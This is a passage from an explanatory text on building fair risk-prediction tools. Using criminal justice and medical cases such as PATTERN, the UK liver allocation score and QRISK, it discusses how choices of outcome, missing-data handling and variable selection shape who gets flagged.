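Many critics of arrest data want tools to predict convictions instead, and Pennsylvania moved its sentencing tool from rearrest to reconviction. Gerchick and Buskey ask for the same change in PATTERN. A large share of arrests never lead to a conviction, and a prisoner's chance of earlier release should not depend on accusations that the state could not prove against other people. The Justice Department refused in 2020, saying that it lacked the data and that a definition similar to other federal agencies' keeps their figures comparable. Comparability is a weak reason, because the agencies could all be using a bad definition. The department may well lack conviction data, but Gerchick and Buskey reply that it ought to know why each person went back to custody. Even without conviction data, the department could stop counting minor rule-breaking.

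A tool that uses convictions as its outcome misses many offences. Across all the incidents in the FBI data, about half of assaults led to an arrest. If victims report two assaults in five, then about one assault in five ends in an arrest. If half of those arrests lead to a conviction, the tool would treat about nine assaults in ten as if they had not happened.

Using conviction as the outcome also corrects less for unequal policing than its supporters hope, because nearly everyone whom a court convicts was first picked out by the police. If courts in Nashville and Memphis both convict half of the people arrested, then 27% of known assaults lead to a conviction in one city and 13% in the other, the same ratio as for arrests. Conviction removes groundless arrests, which helps where police make a lot of them, but it still misses offenders whom the police never looked for. It also adds distortions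 from the courts. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) mentions plea bargaining, which gives defendants a reason to plead guilty whether or not they are guilty, as a possible source of racial bias in criminal records.

Convictions also lag behind offences. If a man commits a robbery 30 months after his release and a court convicts him ten months later, a three-year window for convictions misses the robbery. A developer can avoid this by using the date of the arrest, counting it only if a conviction follows, and waiting another year or two before closing the dataset, though the data will then be older.

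Neither event suits every purpose. When a high score can keep someone locked up, there is a strong case for using conviction, because the person scored is harmed by the errors and the state should have to prove any offence it counts. If the purpose is to decide how many places to fund on a violence prevention course, missing nine assaults in ten is a worse mistake than counting some that were never proved.

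### How long to watch

A longer follow-up window catches more events, but later events have less to do with the decision. Bail tools have another problem if the window closes when the case does, because a defendant whose case takes a year has six times as long to be arrested as one whose case takes two months. Defendants in slow courts then look riskier, even though the delay may not be their fault.

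The clearest example of what a time limit can do comes from medicine. In March 2018 the UK began offering most livers from donors who had died by brain death to named patients on a national list. Before that, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients. For most patients the order on the national list depends on a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines it as a patient's estimated five-year survival with the liver on offer minus the estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Let S₁(t) be the chance of being alive after t years with the transplant and S₀(t) the chance without it. With survival measured as time lived, the benefit over a horizon of h years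 is

B(h) = ∫₀ʰ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

and the scheme sets h at 5. Anything a patient gains after the fifth year counts for nothing.

Amira and Bernard are invented patients whose futures are known for certain. Amira is 30 and would live three more years without a transplant and 35 more years with one. Bernard is 65 and would live one more year without a transplant and 12 more years with one.

| Years counted | Amira's gain in years | Bernard's gain in years |
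| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 17 | 11 |
| No limit | 32 | 11 |

The liver goes to Bernard if the limit is under 14 years and to Amira if it is longer, even though the medical facts about them are the same in either case.

Real scores show a similar pattern. Among patients assessed in Edinburgh, with some synthetic data added, the median score was 1,317 days for those aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although standard measures of disease severity were the same in both groups. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost equal in the two groups, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. The score counts at most 1,826 days of survival, so it leaves out a younger patient's extra decades.

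Nearly all of the gap, however, comes from predicted survival without a transplant rather than from the limit. The score gave older patients 263 days and younger ones 861. If these predictions are right, older patients need a transplant more urgently, and younger patients can more often wait for another liver. The predictions may be wrong, because follow-up was short and the waiting-list data have their own biases.

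A longer horizon would not simply reverse the order either. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients with and without transplants over a horizon of more than twelve years. The survival gain was about the same for patients aged 30 to 49 (6.43 years) and 50 to 69 (6.30 years), but smaller for those under 30 (4.93 years). The patients and method differ from those of the UK score, so the comparison is loose.

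The scheme has a serious argument behind it. In simulations reported in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life across the population. A short horizon is also easier to defend statistically, because predicting survival 20 years out means relying on data from patients treated in a different era of medicine. Results since the scheme began are more mixed. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025), the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the scheme and 6% to 12% in the years after it began.

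The five-year limit appears to have survived so far. The review lists two changes to the score, new estimates in October 2022 and, in May 2023, the removal of a factor for being in hospital. Neither affects the limit. A formal review of the whole scheme followed in 2025, and British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to comment. That September, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) from PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, asked for the weighting of age in the score to be reconsidered and for quality of life to count. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from 3 October, still uses the scheme. Late that year, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) said its statisticians were helping to evaluate and carry out any changes the review required.

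### Checking a definition before relying on it

The most useful check is the one Obermeyer's team ran. Developers build the model on two or more outcomes, using the same records, variables and method, and take the same number of people from the top of each list. They then compare each group's share of the lists, and count how many individuals appear on both. If two lists of 20 have 12 names in common, the selection of the other eight people on each list depends entirely on the definition. If the lists are nearly identical, the argument about definitions matters less than it seemed to, at least for that decision. This check cannot show which definition is right, and it will miss any bias that all the candidate outcomes share, as arrest and conviction do.

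*Fairness-aware Interactive Target Variable Definition*, a 2025 conference paper by Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, presents FairTargetSim, a free tool that lets people who don't write code try the exercise. In its hiring example, the user sets sliders for how much a "good employee" needs each of five mental abilities, such as memory and attention, then repeats this with different settings. The tool labels a sample of real people's test results under each definition, trains a model for each, and charts how the people selected differ by sex, age, education and nationality. Gala and colleagues report that the differences are often large. Because the definitions are made up, the size of the differences is weak evidence about actual employers. The tool is useful because it shows a manager the effect of a choice that a programmer would otherwise make alone, and an agency could adapt the code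 to its own data and outcomes.

Comparing lists shows that the choice of outcome matters, but finding label bias takes a better measure of the true outcome. That measure is usually too expensive to collect for everyone, though affordable for a few hundred people. A hospital could pay doctors to examine 200 patients from each of two groups, all with similar scores. If the doctors found serious illness in 30% of one group and 42% of the other, the 12-point gap would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way, enough to conclude that similar scores go with different rates of illness in the two groups. A gap of 5 points would be within the margin of error. The sample has to include people below the cut point, because those are the people a biased outcome leaves out.

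Surveys that ask people about their own offending are a better measure of crime than arrests because they don't depend on the police, but Fogliato and colleagues note that most of them cover young people in a few places. They also warn that the FBI data alone cannot correct for the bias in arrests. A developer can at least test a tool under different plausible arrest rates. If the order of people's scores changes as the assumed rate varies from 26% to 54%, judges should know that before they compare people from different cities.

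Finally, the developer should publish the definition in enough detail for a stranger to apply it to a case file. For the invented county it might read: "A judge issued a warrant because the defendant did not attend a scheduled hearing within 180 days of release, or before the case closed if that was sooner, according to the county court's database." A defence lawyer can challenge every part of that definition, for example by asking why the limit is 180 days or pointing out that some judges issue warrants far more readily than others. Next to the definition, the developer should list the outcomes the team considered and rejected, and how many people each would have moved on or off the high-risk list.

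## Choosing the records and handling missing values

The county has defined a missed hearing and now needs data from past cases to fit the weights. The developer has to decide whose files to use and what to do about the blanks in them. Both decisions affect who gets a high score.

### Whose records

A tool fitted in one place and period can mislead in another. ASSIGN, a Scottish score for the risk of heart disease and stroke, was based on people whom researchers began recruiting in the 1980s because Scotland had particularly high death rates from these diseases. Most lived in north Glasgow or Edinburgh, and 42.4% of the men smoked, compared with 28% in the general practice records used to build QRISK, a rival score. QRISK's developers gave these figures in the BMJ's *All rapid responses* (2007), a page of letters about their tool, to explain why ASSIGN may overestimate risk in England and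 Wales. Their explanation is plausible, although they had an interest in the comparison.

Developers also leave people out on purpose. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, describe the current version of QRISK, which estimates the chance of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. Its variables include the level of deprivation where the patient lives. The developers excluded anyone without a postcode that gave this figure, including homeless people and people in newly built houses. They thought these patients might be hard to follow up, and that their deprivation scores were unlikely to be missing at random, which would make it unsafe to estimate them. That is a sound statistical reason, but a doctor may still want to score a homeless patient. *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular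 disease risk prediction model*, which tested QRISK3 and filled in missing values as the tool does in use, gave people with no deprivation score the median score, which would treat a homeless person as living in an area of average deprivation.

Even among people who remain in the data, some have more complete records than others. British GPs typically record risk factors only when a patient visits, as *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* points out, and they may screen more people for the factors that earn the practice extra payments. Someone who avoids doctors has little on record, as does a family in Allegheny County that never uses public services.

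A missing outcome is easier to overlook than a missing variable, because it looks the same as an event that never happened. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024) tested QR4, a successor to QRISK3, in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland using only GP records (*Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*). They had no linked hospital or death records for those countries, so they missed some heart attacks and strokes, and the predictions no longer matched the recorded rates. The county would miss outcomes in the same way if it predicted arrests but had no records of arrests in the next state.

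### People whose outcome nobody observed

Nobody knows whether a person who stayed in jail would have come to court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail to illustrate this difficulty, which arises whenever past decisions determine which outcomes (or "labels") the data contain.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge can see things that aren't in the files, such as relatives in the courtroom or a defendant who talks about leaving town. The judge jails 40 people, half of whom would have missed a hearing if released, and releases 60, of whom 20% miss one. The county can record missed hearings only for the people released, so its records show a 20% risk, when the true figure for all 100 is 32%.

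If judges demanded more reassurance before releasing members of one racial group, the people they released from that group would be safer than the group as a whole, and a tool fitted to released people would underestimate the group's risk. Entering "no missed hearing" for everyone in jail would be literally true but worse, because the kinds of people whom judges always jail would appear to have no risk of missing a hearing.

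A common strategy is to use the outcomes of released people to estimate those of jailed people with the same file. Shroff, Feller and Goel explain that this assumes no unmeasured factor affects both the decision and the outcome. That assumption is false for the 100 defendants above.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to test a bail tool that relies less on imputing outcomes for jailed defendants. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 miss a hearing, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 144 do. The developer uses the tool to pick the 100 highest-scoring people among the lenient judge's 900 and treats them as jailed. If 50 of those 100 missed a hearing,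 the remaining 800 include 130 who did. The tool has matched the strict judge's release rate with 14 fewer missed hearings, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

Using such comparisons, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a tool could reduce crime without jailing more people, or reduce jailing without increasing crime. The method assumes that the two judges are about equally good at noticing what the files omit, since the tool starts from the lenient judge's selection and benefits from any skill that went into it. It can test jailing more of the people whom lenient judges release, but it can't show what would happen if a court released the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. The county has no evidence of how those people would behave if released and should not present a score for them as if it did.

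### Why a value is missing

*Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research* (Sterne, White and colleagues, 2009) uses blood pressure readings to illustrate the three standard kinds of missing data.

- **Missing completely at random:** the gaps have nothing to do with the values. The machine broke down.
- **Missing at random:** the missing values differ from the others, but only in ways that the rest of the record explains. Younger people have lower blood pressure and fewer readings, and the file gives their age.
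- **Missing not at random:** a difference remains after using everything in the record. High blood pressure gives people headaches, so they skip the appointment.

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because such gaps do follow a pattern. No test on the data can distinguish them from gaps that are "missing not at random", because the test would need the missing values. A developer therefore has to find out how the records came about, which usually means asking the clerks or nurses who keep them.

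### Five treatments of a blank

Suppose the county has files on 1,000 people, and the item is "any earlier conviction". The files are complete for 800 people, of whom 200 have a conviction and 600 don't. The other 200 people came from the neighbouring county, which does not share its records, and half of them have a conviction. In every group, 40% of people with a conviction miss a hearing, as do 20% of people without one. The table shows what happens to the 200 if the developer takes those two rates from the complete files.

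| Treatment of the blank | Chance given to the 200 | The 100 with a conviction (truly 40%) | The 100 without (truly 20%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the person | None | No score | No score |
| Count as absent | 20% | 20 points too low | Correct |
| Count as present | 40% | Correct | 20 points too high |
| Impute from the complete files | 25% | 15 points too low | 5 points too high |
| Add a "missing" indicator | 30% | 10 points too low | 10 points too high |

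Researchers usually drop incomplete files. Sterne and colleagues note that this does not bias the fitted weights if the reasons for the gaps in the variables are unrelated to the outcome. But a developer can lose most of the data this way. Of the 7.9 million patients used to develop QRISK3, only about 27% had complete entries for weight, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. In the data for QR4, people with complete records tended to be older, and were more likely to be women and to have a medical condition. Dropping files also doesn't settle how to score a future defendant with missing information, whom the court can't drop.

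Counting a blank as absent assumes that anyone with the trait would have a record of it. This is fairly safe for a disease that doctors look for and write down, and QR4 counts blank diagnoses as absent, but it is unsafe for a conviction in a county that does not share its files. The table shows risk understated for 100 people, but whether that hurts them depends on the decision. A low score helps a defendant whose conviction is missing from the data, and the harm falls on the court or a victim instead, but it hurts a patient whose illness is missing because it leads to less care.

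An ordinary calibration test can also miss this error. If the developer fits the weights after turning the blanks into "no", the "no" group has 800 people, of whom 180 miss a hearing, so the tool gives each of them a 22.5% risk. Calibration looks perfect overall, because the tool predicts 260 missed hearings across all 1,000 people and 260 happen. But among the 200 people with blanks, it predicts 45 missed hearings and 60 happen. For the 600 people with complete, clean files, the estimates are 2.5 percentage points too high.

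Counting a blank as present assumes that the person has the trait. The 100 people without a conviction then receive an estimate double their true risk. This approach may suit a hospital that treats a patient with unknown allergies as allergic, because the precaution is a small burden. In a bail court, it requires defendants to prove that they have no record.

Imputation assumes that the values are missing at random. In the complete files one person in four has a conviction, so the developer gives each of the 200 a one-in-four chance, but half of them actually have one. A better model would estimate each person's chance from other facts, such as age and current charge, but its estimates would still be too low if people from the neighbouring county had more convictions than similar locals. Statisticians prefer multiple imputation. The computer makes several copies of the data, fills each blank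 with a random draw from its plausible values, and fits the model to each copy. It then averages the weights and uses the variation between copies to show how much uncertainty the blanks add. Sterne and colleagues suggest that at least 20 copies may be preferable. QRISK3's developers made five, partly because of the limits of their servers.

A "missing" indicator is an extra variable that equals 1 when the value is blank. Of the 200 people with blanks, 60 missed a hearing, so the model gives all 200 a risk of 30%, which is the group's average but not the actual risk of anyone in it. The indicator also makes a missing record a risk factor in itself. A person with no convictions gets 20% with a complete file and 30% with a blank one, though the only difference is where they used to live. The odds ratio is 1.7, which adds one point under the county's rounding rule. Dana, who moved from the neighbouring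 county last year, would go from 3 to 4.

A missing-value indicator is reliable only while values keep going missing for the same reasons. If a neighbouring county starts sharing its conviction records, the few blanks that remain will have different causes, and the indicator's old weight will be wrong. Sterne and colleagues warn that indicators can cause serious bias, though they mainly discuss studies that estimate the effect of a particular factor. Developers who only want a forecast are often less concerned. *Predicting the risk of emergency admission with machine learning* used indicators for whether laboratory tests were recorded, which makes some sense because a doctor who orders a test often suspects a problem. It also imputed weight, smoking and alcohol use, and found that leaving out the imputation barely changed how its models compared with one another.

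One project may need several ways of handling missing data. *Cohort study investigating the relationship between cholesterol, cardiovascular risk score* is a plan for a study of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. It counts unrecorded illnesses as absent, fills gaps in the heart-risk score with the calculator's own values, and adds a "missing" category when it analyses who gets the drugs.

### How QRISK lost the effect of cholesterol

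The first version of QRISK, published in July 2007, shows how badly imputation can go wrong even when experts do it. It used the records of 1.28 million patients, and one of its variables was the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL, the "good" kind. HDL was missing for 70% of patients, so the developers used multiple imputation. *Why we shouldn't ignore measurement error and missingness in our data* (Bartlett, 2010) reports that the resulting hazard ratio was 1.001. A hazard ratio is the factor by which the risk at any moment is multiplied for each extra point on the variable, so the model gave cholesterol almost no effect on heart disease. Among patients with complete records, the hazard ratio was 1.20 for women and 1.25 for men. At 1.25, a man with a cholesterol ratio of 6 has 56% more risk than an otherwise similar man with a ratio of 4, but the published score treated the two men as practically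 the same.

Sterne and colleagues give two main causes, the first being that the imputation left out the outcome. Bartlett adds that it included how long each patient was followed but accidentally omitted whether the follow-up ended in disease. Suppose that people who develop heart disease have an average ratio of 5 and everyone else averages 4. An imputation that doesn't use the outcome fills in about the same values for both groups, so with 70% of values missing, the gap between the groups shrinks from 1 to about 0.3.

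The second cause could have shrunk the effect further. The developers imputed total cholesterol and HDL separately and then divided total cholesterol by HDL. If the imputed HDL is close to zero, the ratio becomes far too large. For example, a total of 5 and an HDL of 0.1 give a ratio of 50, when the average is about 4. Values like that hide the real relationship. *Multiple imputation for an incomplete covariate that is a ratio* later tested several methods on a different group of patients, and this method brought the estimated effect much closer to zero, even though only 9% of the ratios were missing.

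Readers of the BMJ caught the fault because they knew that cholesterol matters. Within three weeks the developers had improved the imputation and reported more plausible figures. They also reported that calibration, and the predictions by age, sex and deprivation, were very similar to the original's. They offered this as reassurance, but it also means that the usual tests would not have exposed the mistake. The fault could have lasted for years if the variable had been obscure or the tool a trade secret.

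### Unrecorded ethnicity, and QRISK in use today

The first QRISK did not use ethnicity. QRISK2 added it in 2008, although practices had recorded it for only about a quarter of patients. Its developers put patients with no recorded ethnicity in the same category as white patients. QRISK3 kept the combined category in 2017, by which time 62% of patients had a recorded ethnicity.

The QRISK3 paper's "white or not recorded" category has 7.0 million people, about 3.0 million of whom had no ethnicity recorded. Of all the patients whose ethnicity was recorded, 82% were white. If the same was true of those with no record, about 540,000 people in the category were not white, or nearly 8% of it. That is too few to change the category's average risk much, so the weights for the other ethnic groups are probably only slightly off.

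The error is larger when the tool scores a patient as white by default. *Survival Benefits of Statins for Primary Prevention*, which had no data on ethnicity and scored everyone as white, notes that QRISK2 then underestimates the risk for people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background. The same default overestimates the risk for people of black Caribbean background and for black African and Chinese men. If a Pakistani man's true risk is one and a half times that of a similar white man, scoring him as white turns a true risk of 12% into an estimate of 8%.

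Those two numbers fall on either side of 10%, a threshold used by NICE, the body that advises the health service in England. In its guideline *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), NICE tells practices to estimate patients' risk from the records they already hold and to give priority for a full assessment to people at 10% or more. The full assessment uses QRISK3 for ages 25 to 84, or QRISK2 if the practice's software is out of date. In October 2025, NICE removed its reference to the online version of QRISK3, which professionals should not use for direct patient care (*Update information*, 2023).

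The first search of patients' records has to fill in missing values, whereas at a full assessment the doctor can ask about smoking and order a cholesterol test. The QRISK calculator replaces a missing weight, blood pressure or cholesterol ratio with the average for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, according to *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*. The test of QRISK3 that copied its handling of missing values also counted patients whose smoking status was unknown as non-smokers. A heavy smoker who never sees a doctor therefore gets a reassuring estimate and is less likely to be invited to the assessment that would correct it. In a 2007 letter to the BMJ, two doctors, Richard McManus and Jonathan Mant, thought QRISK excellent for searching incomplete records but saw no proof that it was better than older scores for a patient with full measurements.

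QR4 no longer treats a missing ethnicity as white, though NICE's guideline still names the earlier score, QRISK3. QR4's developers imputed ethnicity for the 38% of patients without an entry. This is an improvement, because only 71% of patients with an entry were white. The developers don't regard gaps as a serious problem when the score is used, because they expect doctors to ask for anything missing. That is reasonable in a consultation, but not in a search of records, where no doctor is asking the patient.

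### How blanks change error rates between groups

Suppose a hospital offers extra care to patients with diabetes. It has 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and 300 in each group have diabetes. The diabetes field is blank, at random, for 5% of the first group and 30% of the second. If the hospital counts a blank as "no diabetes", it misses 15 people with diabetes in the first group and 90 in the second. The false negative rates are 5% and 30%, although diabetes is equally common in both groups and the rule ignores group membership. Filling each blank with the most common value, which is "no", gives the same result.

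More careful imputation can introduce a different error. If most of the complete files come from one group, it will tend to fill gaps in the other group's files with values typical of the first, unless it takes account of group membership.

*Fairness without Imputation* (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2021) proposes skipping imputation and using decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions. At each question, the tree sends people with a missing value down whichever branch gives the best combination of accuracy and equal treatment of the groups. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023) also argues that filling in missing values first throws away useful information about who has them. Both approaches have the same drawback as a missing-value indicator, because a person's score can depend on a gap that somebody else left in the file.

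Deleting incomplete records may make a tool less fair. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, compared complete and incomplete records in standard research datasets and found that the incomplete ones were usually fairer. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) reviews this and later work, including a method that weights records differently to offset the harm missing values do to fairness, with a small loss of accuracy. It describes the literature as limited. "Fairer" in such studies usually means a smaller gap between groups on some chosen measure, and the datasets are mostly stock examples, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a particular court or hospital.

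Sometimes records don't include people's group membership, such as their race or gender. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) lists some reasons: American credit law originally restricted lenders from collecting such data, France does not collect racial statistics, and privacy rules can stop agencies from sharing what they have. An auditor can estimate group membership instead, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did in 2013 to look for racial disparities in car loans. As the paper's title suggests, such estimates may be good enough to measure a difference across thousands of people, even if they would be an unacceptable basis for treating one person as a man or a woman.

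An auditor can also calculate the range of answers that the available data allow, as *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) does. Suppose a tool flags 20 people out of 100, and census figures show that 30 of the 100 belong to a minority. The tool could have flagged anywhere from none to 20 of the 30, a range too wide to be useful. But suppose 25 of the 30 live in one district with only five other people, and 18 of the people flagged live there. At least 13 of those 18 must belong to the minority. The tool therefore flagged at least 43% of the minority and at most 10% of everyone else, so the auditor can report a large disparity without knowing any individual's race.

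### What a reviewer should ask for

Published studies often report too little about missing data for a reviewer to judge how it was handled. Sterne and colleagues examined 59 articles that used multiple imputation, published in leading medical journals between 2002 and 2007. Only 36 gave any information about how much data was missing. Seven compared people with and without missing data, and seven reported full results both with imputation and from complete records alone.

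A reviewer should first ask for a table showing how often each item is blank in each group and why, if known. The table should include the people the developer excluded and show what score, if any, they will get. The reviewer should then ask for calibration results for people with blanks, which would have exposed the error in the 1,000 files. If the developer imputed missing values, the reviewer should check that the imputation used the outcome, and compare the resulting weights with those from complete records. Someone should be able to explain any large difference, though it doesn't prove a mistake. The reviewer should also ask whether the tool treats blanks the same way in use as it did in development.

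Finally, the developer should produce the results under two treatments of missing data. For a yes-or-no item, the simplest way is to count every blank as absent, then every blank as present. Suppose 30 of the county's 200 people with blanks are "high risk" under the first treatment and 75 under the second. The label then depends on the blank for only 45 people, so a clerk could telephone the neighbouring court about those 45 instead of all 200. Dana scores 3 if the blank means "no" and 4 if it means "yes". With a cut point of 3, she is "high risk" either way. With a cut point of 4, her label depends on the blank, so the judge should not see a label until the clerk has made the call.

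## Selecting variables by predictive performance

The invented county has about thirty facts in each file and must decide which of them the tool will use. One policy is to have a computer test them all and keep whichever improve prediction, without asking why they do. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020), in *Forks Over Knives*, quote Berk and Bleich, who advocate this policy. They would accept even shoe size if it predicted reoffending, and thought the reason "immaterial".

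Minnesota's prison tool, MnSTARR, was built in roughly this way. Its developer considered more than 100 variables in the files of men released from prison between 2003 and 2006, and an automatic procedure kept eight. One of the eight is the number of convictions for giving the police false information, which few people would have thought to include by hand.

### Adding and dropping variables one at a time

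The oldest automatic methods add or remove variables one at a time. Forward selection starts with an empty model, tries each of the 30 variables alone, and keeps the one that improves the fit most. It then tries each of the other 29 alongside it, and continues this way until no remaining variable improves the fit enough. Backward elimination starts with all 30 and repeatedly drops the one that contributes least. Stepwise selection combines the two, so a variable that enters early can drop out later. All three methods avoid comparing every combination of the 30 variables, which would mean fitting more than a billion models. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* (Sauerbrei, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2020) reports that biostatisticians mostly prefer backward elimination because it at least starts with a plausible model.

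Someone has to decide how much a variable must improve prediction to be kept. The usual test is a p-value, the chance that a useless variable would appear to contribute at least this much by luck. Two popular standards, AIC and BIC, set very different limits. AIC, which suits prediction, amounts to keeping a variable if its p-value is below 0.157. BIC, which aims to find the true predictors, uses a limit of 0.032 with 100 files and 0.014 with 400. A variable with a p-value of 0.05 would therefore be kept under AIC but dropped under BIC. AIC's looser limit lets in more useless variables. If all thirty variables were useless, about five would pass it when tested singly.

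Selection also often makes the weights of weak variables too large, because these variables are most likely to be selected when chance makes them look strong. The list of selected variables can change with a new sample. *A comparison of model selection methods for prediction* counts this instability among the critical shortcomings of backward elimination. A reviewer can check how stable the list is by asking the developer to repeat the selection on random resamples of the files and count how often each variable is selected.

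### LASSO

LASSO, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", fits all the weights at once but adds a penalty for their size. The computer looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ(|b1| + |b2| + … + |b30|)

where λ (lambda) sets how strict the penalty is. A weight survives only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Weak weights shrink to exactly zero, which removes their variables.

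To choose λ, the developer typically splits the files into ten parts, fits the model on nine, measures the error on the tenth, and rotates until every part has served as the test. The county might get these results from a range of penalties:

| Penalty | Variables left | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 0.139 |
| Weak | 14 | 0.128 |
| Medium | 7 | 0.130 |
| Strong | 4 | 0.131 |
| Very strong | 2 | 0.140 |

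The model with 14 variables has the lowest error, 0.128. Suppose the standard error of that figure, a measure of how far it might be off by chance, is 0.004. Under the one-standard-error rule, the developer chooses the strictest penalty whose error is no higher than 0.128 + 0.004 = 0.132, which leaves four variables. The rule is a convention that favours short models. Choosing the model with the lowest error instead would add ten variables to the tool and change some defendants' scores.

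*TIMSS 2011 Student and Teacher Predictors for Mathematics Achievement* explains that LASSO tends to produce more stable models than methods that either keep or drop each variable, because its penalty reduces weights gradually.

### Boosting

Boosting builds a score from many small decision trees, each of which sorts people by a few yes-or-no questions.

1. Give everyone the same starting estimate, such as the base rate of 20%.
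2. Fit a small tree to the errors. It might show that 20% is too low for people who have missed a hearing and also have another charge pending.
3. Add a fraction of that correction to the scores.
4. Repeat, often hundreds of times, until the error on separate test files stops falling.

Boosting selects variables as it builds the trees, because a variable that never reduces the error never enters a tree. It also finds combinations that the developer of a checklist might not think of, for instance if youth mattered only for people with a pending charge. But nobody can add up several hundred trees by hand, or easily explain to Dana which of them made her "high risk". Kleinberg and colleagues used boosted trees to predict missed hearings in New York City.

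### The case for using everything

With a cut point of 3, the county's checklist flags 20 people, 10 of whom would miss a hearing if released. Suppose a model with all 30 variables also flags 20 people, 13 of whom would miss a hearing. Using the model would mean three fewer people jailed needlessly and three fewer missed hearings, with no more people in jail. Moving the checklist's cut point can't achieve both. A developer who leaves out a useful variable on principle gives up that improvement, and the people harmed as a result will probably never find out.

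Automatic selection also limits the influence of the developer's preferred theories. Experts can be wrong about which variables matter, and their opinions can introduce bias. A computer applies the same rule to every candidate variable, and another analyst with the same data and settings can usually repeat the process.

This argument is strong where the extra accuracy is real, but a more elaborate method is not always more accurate. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It predicts whether someone will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. They built new models from the tool's 43 items and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of reoffenders flagged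 and the share of everyone else cleared. It was 70.7% for boosting, 70.0% for a points model with whole-number weights, and 55.3% for the existing formula, which missed 84% of the people who reoffended. The new models used a dataset 17 times larger than the one behind the existing formula, which seems to have mattered far more than the choice between boosting and points.

### What the developer still decides

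A computer can select only from the variables it is given. In 2009, RisCanvi's original developers used statistical tests and expert advice to narrow a pool of more than 100 items to 43. Officials also limit the selection when they choose what to record.

The developer also chooses which measure to maximise. AUC measures how well a model ranks the whole population, but an agency with few places to offer cares mainly about the top of the list. Greene and colleagues recommend a measure called lift for such cases. If the county telephones the ten people with a total of 4, it reaches six who would miss a hearing. That is three times the two expected among ten people picked at random, so the lift is 3. The choice of measure can change which model the developer selects. Greene and colleagues cite research in which two methods had very similar AUCs for predicting reoffending, but one was much better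 at ranking the riskiest offenders.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) analyses a contest to forecast evictions, in which the best entry also depended on the measure. One entry had the best overall Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Two others were best at telling evicted families from the rest, one by the Brier score and the other by the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score penalises false certainty so heavily that a single forecast of 0% for a family that is evicted gives an infinite penalty, and several entries received one.

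Some developers fit the model so that one kind of error counts more than another. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) gave extra weight to some cases during boosting, so that failing to flag a person whom police later arrested for violence counted as about eight times as bad as flagging someone they did not. The ratio reflects what many officials say they want, and it affects every tree in the model.

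Developers also choose how strict to be, and can do so at several stages of selection. *Risk factors and a predictive model for delayed extubation in children*, a study of children on ventilators after heart surgery, first discarded variables with a p-value of 0.10 or more when tested alone, then applied LASSO with the one-standard-error rule to the rest, and finished with backward elimination. The first filter is risky because a variable that looks useless alone can matter once the model accounts for others. For backward elimination, *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* describes a plan to compare thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5. A reviewer should ask for the full list of candidate variables, the measure used to select them and every threshold, and ask whether the developer fixed these before seeing the results.

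### How an extra variable can make a tool worse

The case for using every available variable assumes that better prediction of the recorded event means better prediction of the real one. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this can be false when there is label bias.

Two hypothetical men, Ray and Colin, were each arrested twice in the past year. Police make an arrest for half of the offences in Ray's area and a fifth of those in Colin's, so Ray committed about four offences and Colin about ten. If similar people in both areas average six offences a year, and a person's offending tends to move halfway back to that average, Ray should commit five offences next year and Colin eight. But Ray can expect more arrests than Colin, 2.5 (half of five) compared with 1.6 (a fifth of eight).

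A model that uses only past arrests gives the two men the same score. If the developer adds the area, Ray's score rises above Colin's. The difference is correct for arrests but wrong for crimes, and adding the area would improve the model's results on any test against arrest records.

The theorem behind this is general. As before, Y is the true outcome and Y′ the proxy. X stands for the variables already in the model and Z for the one the developer might add. Let D be the change that Z makes to a person's score:

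D = E[Y′ | X, Z] − E[Y′ | X]

Adding Z then changes the average squared error, measured against the true outcome, by

E[D²] − 2E[Cov(D, Y | X)]

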